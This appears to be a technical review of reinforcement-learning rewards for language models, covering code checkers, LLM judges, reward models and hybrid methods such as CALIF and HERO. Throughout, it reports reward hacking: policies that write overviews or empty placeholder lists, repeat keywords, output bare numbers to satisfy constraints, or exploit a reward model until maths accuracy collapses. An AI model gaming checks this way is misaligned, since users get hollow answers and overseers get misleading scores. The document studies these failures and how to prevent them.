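Weng and colleagues found a similar benefit from code in a controlled comparison. When they added checkers to the rubric and overall scores, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 65.7 to 69.2 on IFEval and from 19.3 to 21.3 on Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench. Its writing score also rose, from 58.4 to 59.3, so the added emphasis on mechanical constraints apparently didn't harm its writing.

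The evidence from checklists is less favourable to code. Viswanathan and colleagues trained with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected replies instead of scoring new replies during training. They sampled two replies to each of 130,000 prompts and kept the 40 per cent of pairs that differed most on some checklist item. This improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, which adds constraints one at a time, the share of replies that met every constraint rose from 71.4 to 75.3 per cent. On InFoBench, the share of requirements met rose from 78.1 to 84.1 per cent. The strict IFEval score barely changed, from 72.5 to 72.6.

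Much of this gain seems to come from splitting the request. When the same judge gave each reply a single overall score, the trained model scored 70.3 per cent on FollowBench and 76.1 per cent on InFoBench, both lower than before training. Skywork, a leading reward model, was better than the checklists at predicting which reply people prefer, and training with it gave larger gains on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat. But training with Skywork also lowered the strict IFEval score to 68.0 per cent and the FollowBench score to 69.5 per cent.

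How much the programs contributed is unclear. On FollowBench, the trained model reached 73.6 per cent with programs alone, 73.8 with the judge alone and 75.3 with both. Oddly, removing the programs improved performance on format, where they should help most, and reduced it on content. When the team started from the base model, which had not learned to follow instructions, training without programs reached 55.3 per cent on FollowBench, against 51.7 with them. If the sorter followed its instructions, few items had programs, and these differences may be mostly noise.

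RLR3 beat ordinary RLVR, which scored only the final answer, on all three sets of training data. The average scores across 15 benchmarks were 77.7 against 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4, and 78.2 against 77.4. The starting model scored 73.5. The researchers used the same benchmarks to pick the best checkpoint of each run. They didn't train a version without the gate, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from treating essential criteria differently and how much from scoring more of each reply.

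### Overviews in place of answers

In early experiments with checklists, models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer. For the lift, such a reply might read, "This warm notice tells Riverside House residents about the lift closure and explains that the front desk can help." It is short enough and contains the phrase, so it passes both programs. A lenient judge might also accept the tone and the content, since the reply mentions them. Although every item on the list has a score, none checks whether the reply is a notice that the manager could pin to the wall.

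Viswanathan and colleagues suspected reward hacking and added one "universal requirement", with the maximum weight, to every checklist. Under this requirement, the reply must directly address the request without unnecessary material, in a manner that suits the context. They don't report how often overviews appeared before or after the change. The episode is evidence that training on fixed pairs doesn't prevent gaming. A policy trained with DPO can't search for new weaknesses in the scorer, but it will learn to write overviews if they win enough of the pairs.

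### Errors in sorting and in the generated code

Some requirements that need a judge can look as if code could check them. Weng and colleagues warn their sorter against sending "at least 200 words in the main body" to code, because a program would have to identify the main body. They also tell it not to turn the subject of a request into a required keyword. A good essay on cars and climate policy might say "vehicles" throughout, and a checker that searched for "cars" would fail it. Their main safeguard is a fixed list of constraint types, and anything that doesn't clearly fit the list goes to the rubric. This caution does little harm, because the rubric can still score a length limit that the sorter misses, though less accurately.

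A correct tag helps only if the scoring model follows it. Before training, RLR3's scoring model used the right path and function for only 82.0 per cent of criteria. Yu and colleagues trained it on the combined verdicts of several stronger models, which raised this to 100 per cent. Its accuracy on individual criteria, measured as agreement with the stronger models rather than with people, rose from 71.7 to 95.0 per cent.

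Bugs in the checkers are harder to rule out. Peng and colleagues reviewed their generated code by hand and found almost no errors. Yet one worked example in the prompt for writing that code has a bug. It checks that "huge" appears three times by counting every occurrence of those four letters, so it also counts "hugely". The checker would reject a reply that used "huge" three times and "hugely" once.

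Peng and colleagues' sorter has a model check what language a reply is in, while Weng and colleagues allow code to do it. Weng and colleagues' example check for English rejects any text with Chinese, Cyrillic or Arabic characters, then requires at least 20 Latin letters and two common words from a list that includes "is", "in" and "of". Those three words are also common in Dutch, so most Dutch replies would pass, and an English reply that quoted one Russian word would fail.

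Weng and colleagues run each new checker once, ask for a rewrite if it crashes or takes too long, and discard it after three failed rewrites. This catches broken code but misses code that runs smoothly and gives the wrong verdict, such as the check for English. To find those errors, a developer needs replies whose correct verdict is already known. AutoIF, an earlier system, generated test cases for this purpose. Viswanathan and colleagues cite it but chose a simpler approach, telling the sorter to be cautious. RLR3 includes a partial test. When a trusted answer exists, the model that writes the rubric must confirm that this answer would satisfy every essential criterion. This can expose a criterion that rejects good replies, but not one that accepts bad ones.

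Averaging a program's score with a judge's gives some protection against such false positives. In one of Viswanathan and colleagues' examples, the user wanted a greeting translated into Spanish, and one reply was a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments. The program gave it 100 and the judge gave it 0, so the merged score was 50. Using the program's score alone would have given the jumble full marks for that requirement. But averaging also let the overlong lift notice win, because the judge's mistaken score offset the program's correct one.

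## Format constraints rewarded by code alone

A developer can avoid merging scores by rewarding only what code can check. For the lift notice, code would count the words and search for "Riverside House", but the tone and the offer of help at the front desk would not affect the reward. In the VerIF experiments, a model trained this way got worse on a benchmark with many kinds of constraint. Other studies have measured how this kind of training affects the rest of the answer.

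### IFEval's 25 constraints and Tülu 3

Most of this work builds on IFEval, a Google benchmark introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The paper lists 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, including word limits, required and forbidden words, a set number of bullet points, replies entirely in capitals and replies without commas. Each of the benchmark's 541 prompts adds one or more of these constraints to an ordinary request.

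The IFEval team warned that very few instructions can be checked perfectly. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, a plain string match rejects the email because of the added asterisks. IFEval therefore has a strict score, which checks the reply as written, and a loose score, which also accepts a reply that passes after the program removes the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The loose score reduces false negatives but adds false positives, since an overlong reply may pass once the program deletes its first line.

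The checks don't test whether the reply answers the request. In one example, the model has fewer than 487 words to say who built the first artificial ice rink, and any reply within that limit passes, even if it names the wrong person. This is reasonable in a test of one narrow skill, but it matters more when the same checks supply the reward.

In *Tulu 3* (2024), the report that introduced the term RLVR, the Allen Institute for AI used code alone to reward format constraints. The team attached IFEval constraints to 14,973 prompts, mixed these with a similar number of maths problems, and gave a reward of 10 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 82.4 per cent, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, rose slightly from 33.5 to 34.5 per cent.

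Some runs reached 84.8 per cent on IFEval, but those models tended to do worse elsewhere, so the team chose others. When the penalty for drifting from the reference model was weak, the policy learned to write replies with no meaningful content. A penalty ten times stronger mostly prevented this. But in one sample that the team presents as normal, the user asked for the length of a pen, in five paragraphs separated by asterisks, and the reply consisted of "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on up to five.

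### Training harder on constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues trained much more heavily on constraints. They suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 constraint types and little else, so they wrote the 58 constraints of IFBench for testing and another 29 for training. IFBench's constraints include nesting brackets five levels deep and writing two statements for every question. They started from the version of Tülu 3 8B that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and trained it with GRPO on prompts that carried several constraints each. The reward was a weighted sum of the checkers' results.

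The model's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 per cent and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The paper treats the training and test constraints as separate, although at least one, which puts a keyword at a specified position in a specified sentence, is in both lists. Most of the IFBench gain therefore probably reflects skills that carry over, such as counting and copying. But the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests ordinary conversation, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 per cent, while its scores for school maths and general knowledge fell by only one or two points.

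One prompt shows how a reply can earn the reward without answering the question. A flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and each yuan cut from the price sells 25 more. The user asks which price cut gives the highest profit. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, four more keywords including "shoulder", and at least six highlighted passages. The trained model's reply repeats the five keywords in bold over and over and never mentions flowers or prices.

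Working "shoulder" into a long solution about flower prices is awkward, while repeating the keywords is easy and earns the same reward. Repetition probably also passes the check more reliably, so it would earn more over many rollouts. The unscored half of this request didn't require judgement, because a program could have searched the response for the best price cut, 19.60 yuan, and the resulting daily profit, 10,404 yuan.

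### A bonus or penalty from a reward model

To make the policy answer the request as well, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on general preferences. It affects the reward only when the reply has already earned something from the checkers. With V as the checkers' reward and S as the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

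The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score over a large set of replies.

Suppose a user asks for exactly three bullet points on how to remove a wine stain, and the policy produces three rollouts. The reward model scores are invented. The last two columns give the GRPO advantages with V and then F as the reward.

| Reply | V | S | F | Advantage, code alone | Advantage, with reward model |
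|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bullets of useful advice | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.37 |
| Three bullets reading "First point", "Second point", "Third point" | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.39 |
| Useful advice in a paragraph | 0 | 9 | 0 | −1.41 | −0.98 |

With code alone, training encourages the empty bullets as strongly as the useful ones. Adding the reward model makes the empty reply's advantage negative, but that reply still earns more than the useful paragraph. If no rollout had combined good advice with three bullets, training would have pushed the policy towards the empty reply.

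The repair also weakens as constraints are added, because V grows while the bonus and penalty stay fixed. If each constraint adds 1 to V, a reply to the flower-shop prompt that meets all four by repeating keywords earns 3.5 even after the penalty, whereas a correct solution that meets two of the four earns only 3 with the bonus.

After 1,100 steps with this reward, the model scored 86.1 per cent on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval. This recovered more than four-fifths of the AlpacaEval loss from training on code alone, but lost about half of the gain on IFEval and three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. Some of that difference may come from shorter training, since the paper describes typical runs of about 2,000 steps.

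The Tülu 3 team advised against adding a reward model's scores to the checkers' rewards because doing so made results noisier. However, they tested this on school maths problems, where the checker already scores the answer. A format checker scores only the format, so a reward model's scores add more information there.

### Full marks for empty answers

By 2026, the problem was visible in the strongest models. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured constraint satisfaction and response quality on IFBench. *Constraint satisfaction* is the percentage of prompts on which the reply passes the checks, with loose scoring. *Response quality* is a score from 1 to 10 that language-model judges give for how well the reply answers the request with its constraint removed.

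Frontier models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality. Every model in the comparison did well without constraints, but adding one lowered quality most in the models that were best at satisfying them. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received one request alone, it gave a full explanation and scored 9.33 for quality. When the reply also had to contain exactly five numbers, it wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. IFBench counts that reply as a success. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, uses IFBench's constraint scores as its only measure of instruction-following, so a developer who trains a model to write such replies can raise that model's ranking.

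A correlation across models from different companies can't show that training on constraints caused the drop. Better evidence comes from the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models, because the institute publishes versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues compared three such pairs, and in all three, constraint satisfaction rose and response quality fell. The institute's own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives less uniform results for the versions that reason before answering:

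| Model | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| 32B, before reinforcement learning | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| 32B, after 750 steps | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| 32B, after 2,300 steps | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| 7B, before reinforcement learning | 28.3 | 50.6 |
| 7B, after reinforcement learning | 41.6 | 52.1 |

The larger model's AlpacaEval score fell as its IFBench score rose, and each drop was several times the run-to-run variation of about 1.2 points. The smaller model's AlpacaEval score did not fall. AlpacaEval's requests rarely include constraints like IFBench's, so a model can maintain its AlpacaEval score and still give answers with little substance when a user adds such a constraint. The training also included other tasks, such as maths and coding, so the constraints may not explain all of the larger model's decline.

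### The term missing from the reward

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what a code-only reward omits. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the reply. The policy should produce replies that are probable given both x and c. In logarithms, the rule gives

$$\log P(y \mid x, c) = \log P(c \mid x, y) + \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(c \mid x)$$

The last term on the right is the same for every reply, so the best reply is the one that maximises the sum of the other two.

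The first term concerns whether the reply meets the constraints, and the checkers serve as a proxy for it. The second is the probability of the reply given the request alone. The code-only reward leaves this second term out, so it can fall during training, as it did in the Olmo 3 pairs.

The obvious remedy is to estimate the second term and add it to the reward. A frozen copy of the policy from before training can supply the estimate, as the average log-probability of the reply's tokens:

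$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the reply. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, by giving replies that earned any reward from the checkers a bonus proportional to e^ℓ. The average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, so the typical probability of a token rose from 22 to 51 per cent. But response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 that code alone produced.

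The policy had learned to repeat itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model assigns a high probability to it appearing again, so each repetition raises the average log-probability per token. The average reply length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences in a reply fell from 71 to 18 per cent. The term in Bayes' rule is the sum of the log-probabilities, which falls with every extra token. Using the sum would have discouraged long repetition but favoured very short replies, which code-only training already encourages.

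### A band of acceptable likelihood

The method that Yoon and colleagues propose, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards likelihood only within limits. Before training, the frozen policy answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The method then computes the likelihood of both answers given the request alone. The constrained answer sets the lower limit, ℓ₀, and the unconstrained one sets the upper limit, ℓ₁. If v is the fraction of constraints that a rollout meets and ℓ is its likelihood, the reward is

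$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with α set to 0.1. The lower limit allows for the fact that a constraint usually makes an answer less natural, because it comes from a reply that had to cope with the same constraint. The upper limit rests on the idea that an answer under a constraint has no good reason to be more predictable than an answer without one. If the limits come out in the wrong order, nothing earns the bonus.

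One prompt is a request for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The likelihoods in the table are invented, with limits of −1.4 and −0.8.

| Reply | Meets the constraint | ℓ | Code alone | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vague sentence with an emoji | Yes | −5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| A full explanation with emoji | Yes | −1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| The same sentence and emoji 50 times | Yes | −0.3 | 1 | 0 |
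| A full explanation without emoji | No | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

CALIF does not penalise the vague sentence. In a GRPO group of these four rollouts, the vague sentence has an advantage of 0.90 and the full explanation has 1.09, so training encourages both. The bonus matters more once the policy has learned to use the emoji. If all four rollouts meet the constraint and only one falls within the band, GRPO's rescaling turns the small bonus into a strong push towards that one. Code alone would give no signal in that case.

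The frozen policy is itself a trained model, so CALIF is a hybrid reward, meaning one that combines checkers with a learned scorer. It is cheap because training with a penalty for drift already keeps the frozen policy in memory. The researchers compared it with code-only training in five settings, using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with and without reasoning:

| Average over five settings | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
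|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Code alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept quality at its starting level and achieved about 43 per cent of the gain in constraint satisfaction. As with the reward-model repair, much of the benchmark improvement disappeared when the reward discouraged empty answers. Some of the lost improvement was of little use to users because it came from replies like DeepSeek's five numbers.

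On three other benchmarks, which score constraints and content against rubrics, CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training with code rewards alone did so in 14. Code alone beat CALIF in only four comparisons, all on format, the category closest to the constraints used in training.

Both limits were necessary. When the researchers removed the lower one for Qwen3-1.7B, quality fell to 2.16, the same as with code alone. Removing the upper one lowered it to 3.51. A stronger penalty for drift was a poor substitute for the limits. Code-only training with a penalty 50 times the usual size kept quality at 3.98 but raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.2 to 23.0, compared with 28.8 under CALIF.

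A language-model judge can supply the bonus instead, as the reward model did for Pyatkin and colleagues. Yoon and colleagues tested this on two models, each with a weaker and a stronger judge. Training with a judge produced higher response quality than CALIF in three of the four runs, but lower constraint satisfaction in all four. The quality comparison favours the judges, because the researchers measured quality with the same prompt the judges had used in training, while CALIF was trained without a judge.

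Its weakness is that it treats the starting model as the standard. A reply that was likely under that model isn't necessarily correct or useful, and an average quality of 4.59 out of 10 leaves a lot to improve. An unusually good answer may also fall outside the band.

### Constraints that conflict with a good answer

The reward would not be the cause of a drop in quality if the constraints themselves ruled out good answers. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, which no one would expect of the best summary. They checked their prompts by hand to avoid cases where a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both. Even so, at least two of IFBench's 58 constraints require the model to repeat some text and ignore the request. Because the judges see only the request, a reply that follows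 such a constraint exactly gets a low mark for quality.

Putting the format first can also be right. If another program will parse the reply as structured data, a thoughtful answer in prose is useless to the person who asked.

Conflict doesn't explain most of the loss, though. On prompts where a model's replies passed the checks both before and after code-only training, quality still fell by an average of 1.26 points, even though the model had already found a better answer that met the constraint. One prompt asked what a piece of code does and allowed no word to appear more than five times. Before training, the model explained the code in three sentences. After code-only training, it replied "config". Both replies passed. On prompts where the replies failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with code alone and by only 0.28 with CALIF. The two methods passed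 different sets of prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for the constraints alone to explain.

### Reliance on language-model judges

Another objection is that all these quality scores come from language models, and neither study reports ratings by people. The judge is prompted to consider depth and creativity, so it may favour long replies, and code-only training cut the average reply of Qwen3-1.7B from 485 tokens to 152. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well judges rank replies to the same instruction, found significant deficiencies in current models. The size of the quality loss is therefore uncertain. But length bias can't easily explain the fall on AlpacaEval, because that score is corrected for length.

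In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) wrote trap prompts and used code, rather than a judge, to detect replies that exploit the checkers. One trap asks for the title of a blog post in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", and the code checks whether the reply copies the placeholder instead of inventing a title. Other traps test for dummy lists and words repeated to reach a required length. The traps were not part of the reward, so the policy had no incentive to avoid them. When Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with only programmatic checks as the reward, the share of traps on which it exploited the checkers reached 65.7 per cent. A penalty for drift did not solve the problem. The rate was 7.6 per cent when a language model also had to judge that the reply did what the user intended.

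## A maths checker combined with a reward model

The format checkers in IFEval and IFBench can pass a reply that ignores the question, whereas maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, measured both kinds of error on 250 problems whose answers are hard to check. Three language models answered each problem, giving 750 responses, about half of them correct. The researchers tried several pass marks for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths.

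| Scorer | Correct answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Checker: math_reward | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Checker: Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| Checker: math_verify in verl | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Small language model trained to compare answers (general-verifier) | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, pass mark 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, pass mark 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

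The strictest checker accepted about 39 of the roughly 386 correct answers. At its lowest pass mark, the reward model accepted about 354 of them, along with roughly 169 wrong ones. At a pass mark of 7, it still didn't judge correctness well, because it accepted fewer correct answers than the checker in verl (a software framework for reinforcement learning) and passed 18 per cent of the wrong ones. The paper doesn't explain who or what decided which responses were correct.

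These problems are unusually hard for checkers to grade because half of them were chosen for answer formats that cause false negatives. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, rule-based checkers accept 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers in mathematics on average, and at least 99 per cent of the answers they accept are correct. On general science questions they accept only 35 to 58 per cent of correct answers.

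### How correct answers fail

A maths checker finds the final answer in the response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. Each step can go wrong. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the model put four pairs of numbers in four separate boxes, and the strictest checker rejected them because the reference listed all four together. In another, the reference listed the numbers 10 to 14 before −2 to 2, and the Math-Verify library rejected the model's answer, which listed −2 to 2 first.

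Differences in notation cause similar trouble. A checker may fail to match −4ni with −4in, or a product over n with the same product over m. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as an example. *TinyV* (2025), which compiled the 250 problems, found that the main cause of false negatives was ordinary words in the response or the reference.

*Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5 per cent were correct. The same audit found that one checker always accepts a wrong answer that is off by one when the reference is 10,000 or more, presumably because it tolerates small relative errors. Developers can look for both kinds of error without a human or a stronger model to settle disputes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites a correct answer in a way that can't change its meaning, so any rejection must be a false negative.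 If the checker still accepts the answer after a change that does alter its meaning, that is a false positive.

A checker that misjudges one rollout will probably also misjudge others for the same prompt. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, estimated a correlation of 0.53 between these errors. The cause may be a shared answer format, though Xin did not separate this from the difficulty of the prompt. A policy can therefore solve a problem eight times and get no reward.

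### Principia VerifyBench

One remedy is to have a language model compare the answers. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) on answers such as matrices, intervals and piecewise functions. They took 200 cases in which the Math-Verify library and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference, half accepted only by the library and half only by o3. Two people labelled each case, and the 168 they agreed on became the benchmark Principia VerifyBench.

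o3 was right in 94 per cent of these cases and the library in 6 per cent. The second figure isn't a general error rate. The benchmark leaves out every case in which the two scorers agreed, and when they disagree exactly one of them can be right, so the two percentages are a single result. Other language models, which had no part in selecting the cases, also did well. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people in 95 per cent of cases and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 92 per cent.

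The paper's worked examples are all correct answers that the library rejected, but the paper's precision and recall figures imply that the library accepted 93 of the 168 answers and that 88 of those 93 were wrong. Programmatic checkers are known for almost never passing a wrong answer, but that reputation comes largely from problems with simple answers and may not hold for more complicated ones.

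Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each of three scorers. DeepScaleR consists of competition problems, many with numerical answers, while the Principia Collection requires complicated mathematical objects as answers. The scores are averages over tests with several types of answer.

| Scorer during training | DeepScaleR | Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.3 | 13.3 |
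| Math-Verify library | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of scorer hardly mattered when most answers were simple. But training with general-verifier on complicated answers made the model worse, even though the verifier had agreed with people on 83 per cent of the benchmark. The model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 12.5 to 0.4 per cent. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a lenient or harsh grader can't explain the drop. The model may have learned to exploit general-verifier, but the paper doesn't examine its responses for this. GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage in the comparison because it had also written the reference answers in the Principia Collection.

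### Rescaling within the checker's groups

Tao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, kept the checker and added a reward model in a subordinate role. Their method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), starts with a group of rollouts for one problem. The checker splits them into those that pass and those that fail. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores separately within each of these sets, so that the lowest score goes to the bottom of a narrow range and the highest to the top:

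$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha \cdot \dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the rollout fails} \\[2ex] (1 - \beta) + 2\beta \cdot \dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the rollout passes} \end{cases}$$

Here s is the reward model's score, s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores among rollouts with the same verdict, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For problems that are easy to verify, α and β are both 0.05, so failures get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passes get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. As long as α and β add up to less than 1, no failure can get as high a reward as a pass.

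Suppose the problem is to solve x² = 5x − 6, the reference answer is "2, 3", and the policy produces four rollouts. The reward model's scores are invented for this example.

| Rollout | Checker | Reward model | HERO's reward | Difference from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear working, "2, 3" | Pass | 9 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| Muddled working, "2, 3" | Pass | 4 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Clear working, "two and three" | Fail | 8 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
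| Wrong answer, "1, 6" | Fail | 1 | −0.05 | −0.55 |

With the checker alone, the differences would be 0.5 for each pass and −0.5 for each failure. HERO rewards the clear solution slightly more than the muddled one, but training still discourages the correct answer written in words almost as strongly as the wrong one.

The reward model matters more when the checker rejects every rollout. Suppose this happens to four rollouts on a harder problem, and the reward model scores them 8, 6, 2 and 0. With the checker alone, the policy would learn nothing from them. HERO gives them rewards of 0.05, 0.025, −0.025 and −0.05, so the policy moves towards the rollout that scored 8. This helps if that rollout is a correct answer in an unexpected format. But it could also be a persuasive wrong answer, and the checker can't counteract the mistake because it rejected all four rollouts equally.

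HERO also gives each problem a weight, based on how much the reward model's scores vary:

$$w = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min}) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma - \bar{\sigma})}}, \qquad r_{\text{final}} = w \cdot \hat{r}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores in the group and σ̄ is its running average over training. The paper's main text sets the minimum weight to 0.5, the maximum to 2 and k to 5, while its appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6. In the quadratic example σ is 3.20. If the running average is 3, the main text's settings give a weight of 1.60, and the clear solution's advantage rises from 0.55 to 0.88.

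The idea is that the policy can learn a lot from a problem whose scores vary widely. The weight also limits a side effect of the rescaling, which stretches any set of scores to the full range. Four failures with scores of 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 would earn rewards from −0.05 to 0.05, although the differences are probably noise. Their weight would be close to 0.5, so the noise would still affect training, but only about a quarter as strongly as it would at the maximum weight.

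These weights would have no effect under standard GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any factor that multiplies every reward in the group. A reader pointed this out on the Hugging Face discussion page for *Hybrid Reinforcement*, and one of the paper's authors replied that the team had removed the normalisation during training and forgotten to mention it. The training software, verl, documents a setting for this in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*. The omission matters for reproducing the method, because dividing would also have given the four rejected rollouts roughly as much influence as a group with passes and failures. The author didn't say whether the runs with the checker alone used the same setting. If they didn't, some of HERO's advantage may come from removing the normalisation.

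### Results on two small models

Tao and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, then trained it on 2,000 problems with each type of reward. The easy-to-verify tests are four maths benchmarks that a checker can score. The hard-to-verify tests are the 250 problems from *TinyV* and about 750 textbook questions, for which GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference.

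| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| | Checker | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| | Checker | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| | Checker | 56.1 | 58.9 |
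| | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

(The paper's text describes the 47.4 as a score on the hard-to-verify tests, but its results table shows that it belongs to the easy ones. The reward model also has identical scores on all four easy benchmarks in two of the settings, which looks like a copying error.)

HERO had the highest average in every setting. Its largest gain came from training on easy-to-verify problems, where the checker's verdicts are most reliable. After 300 steps on these problems, the policy trained with HERO also received a higher reward from the checker, about 0.75 to 0.78 per rollout, compared with about 0.63 for the policy trained on the checker's reward alone. This may be because the HERO policy learned from groups in which every rollout failed.

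When trained on hard-to-verify problems, HERO beat the best alternative by only about two points. The researchers attribute this to the checker rarely passing anything, which left most of the signal to come from the reward model. How they chose the problems may also have contributed. They generated an answer to each candidate problem and counted the problem as hard to verify if the checker rejected that answer. Checkers also reject wrong answers, so the set probably includes many problems that were hard to solve rather than hard to verify.

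HERO's gains were smaller on the other base model, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, when it was trained on easy-to-verify problems. On the easy tests, HERO scored 40.1, against 38.1 for the reward model and 37.6 for the checker. On the hard tests, it scored 32.6, against 28.7 for the reward model and 30.3 for the checker. On the 250 problems from *TinyV*, it scored 28.4, lower than the reward model or the checker alone. With hard-to-verify training problems, HERO led the reward model by 5.6 points on the easy tests and 3.7 on the hard ones, so OctoThinker did not show the same pattern as Qwen.

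A language model that judges whether answers match is a stronger baseline for HERO than the checker. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct supplied the reward on easy-to-verify problems, the policy scored 58.1 on the easy-to-verify tests and 62.5 on the hard-to-verify ones. On the hard-to-verify tests, this achieved more than half of HERO's improvement over the checker, without rescaling or weights.

### Why the reward model needed limits

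The researchers also ran longer training with the reward model alone. On hard-to-verify problems, its average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, one of the easy tests, fell from about 75 per cent at step 50 to below 20 per cent at step 100, and to nearly zero by step 150. On easy-to-verify problems, accuracy settled at about 80 per cent. The fall on MATH500 is clearer evidence of reward hacking than DeepSeek's curve for R1, because the reward model was scoring maths and the policy got worse at maths.

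Simply adding the two signals together, with the checker given 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the weight, did not help much. In this table and the next, "hard" means only the 250 problems from *TinyV*, and all the runs used easy-to-verify training problems.

| Reward | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Checker 10%, reward model 90% | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Checker 50%, reward model 50% | 58.7 | 61.4 |
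| Checker 90%, reward model 10% | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The paper describes naive mixing as destabilising, but the results of mixing are mostly close to those of the checker alone. One likely problem is that the checker and the reward model score on different scales. If the mix used raw scores, a failure that the reward model scored 12 would earn 1.2 even with 90 per cent of the weight on the checker, while a pass that the reward model scored 1 would earn 1.0.

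HERO's parts contributed unequally:

| Version of HERO | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No rescaled scores | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Rescaled scores for passes only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Rescaled scores for failures only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Both, without weighting problems | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Both, with weighting | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Ranking the failures helped more than ranking the passes. A rejected rollout may contain a small mistake, an unworkable method or a correct answer in the wrong format, and the checker gives all three the same score.

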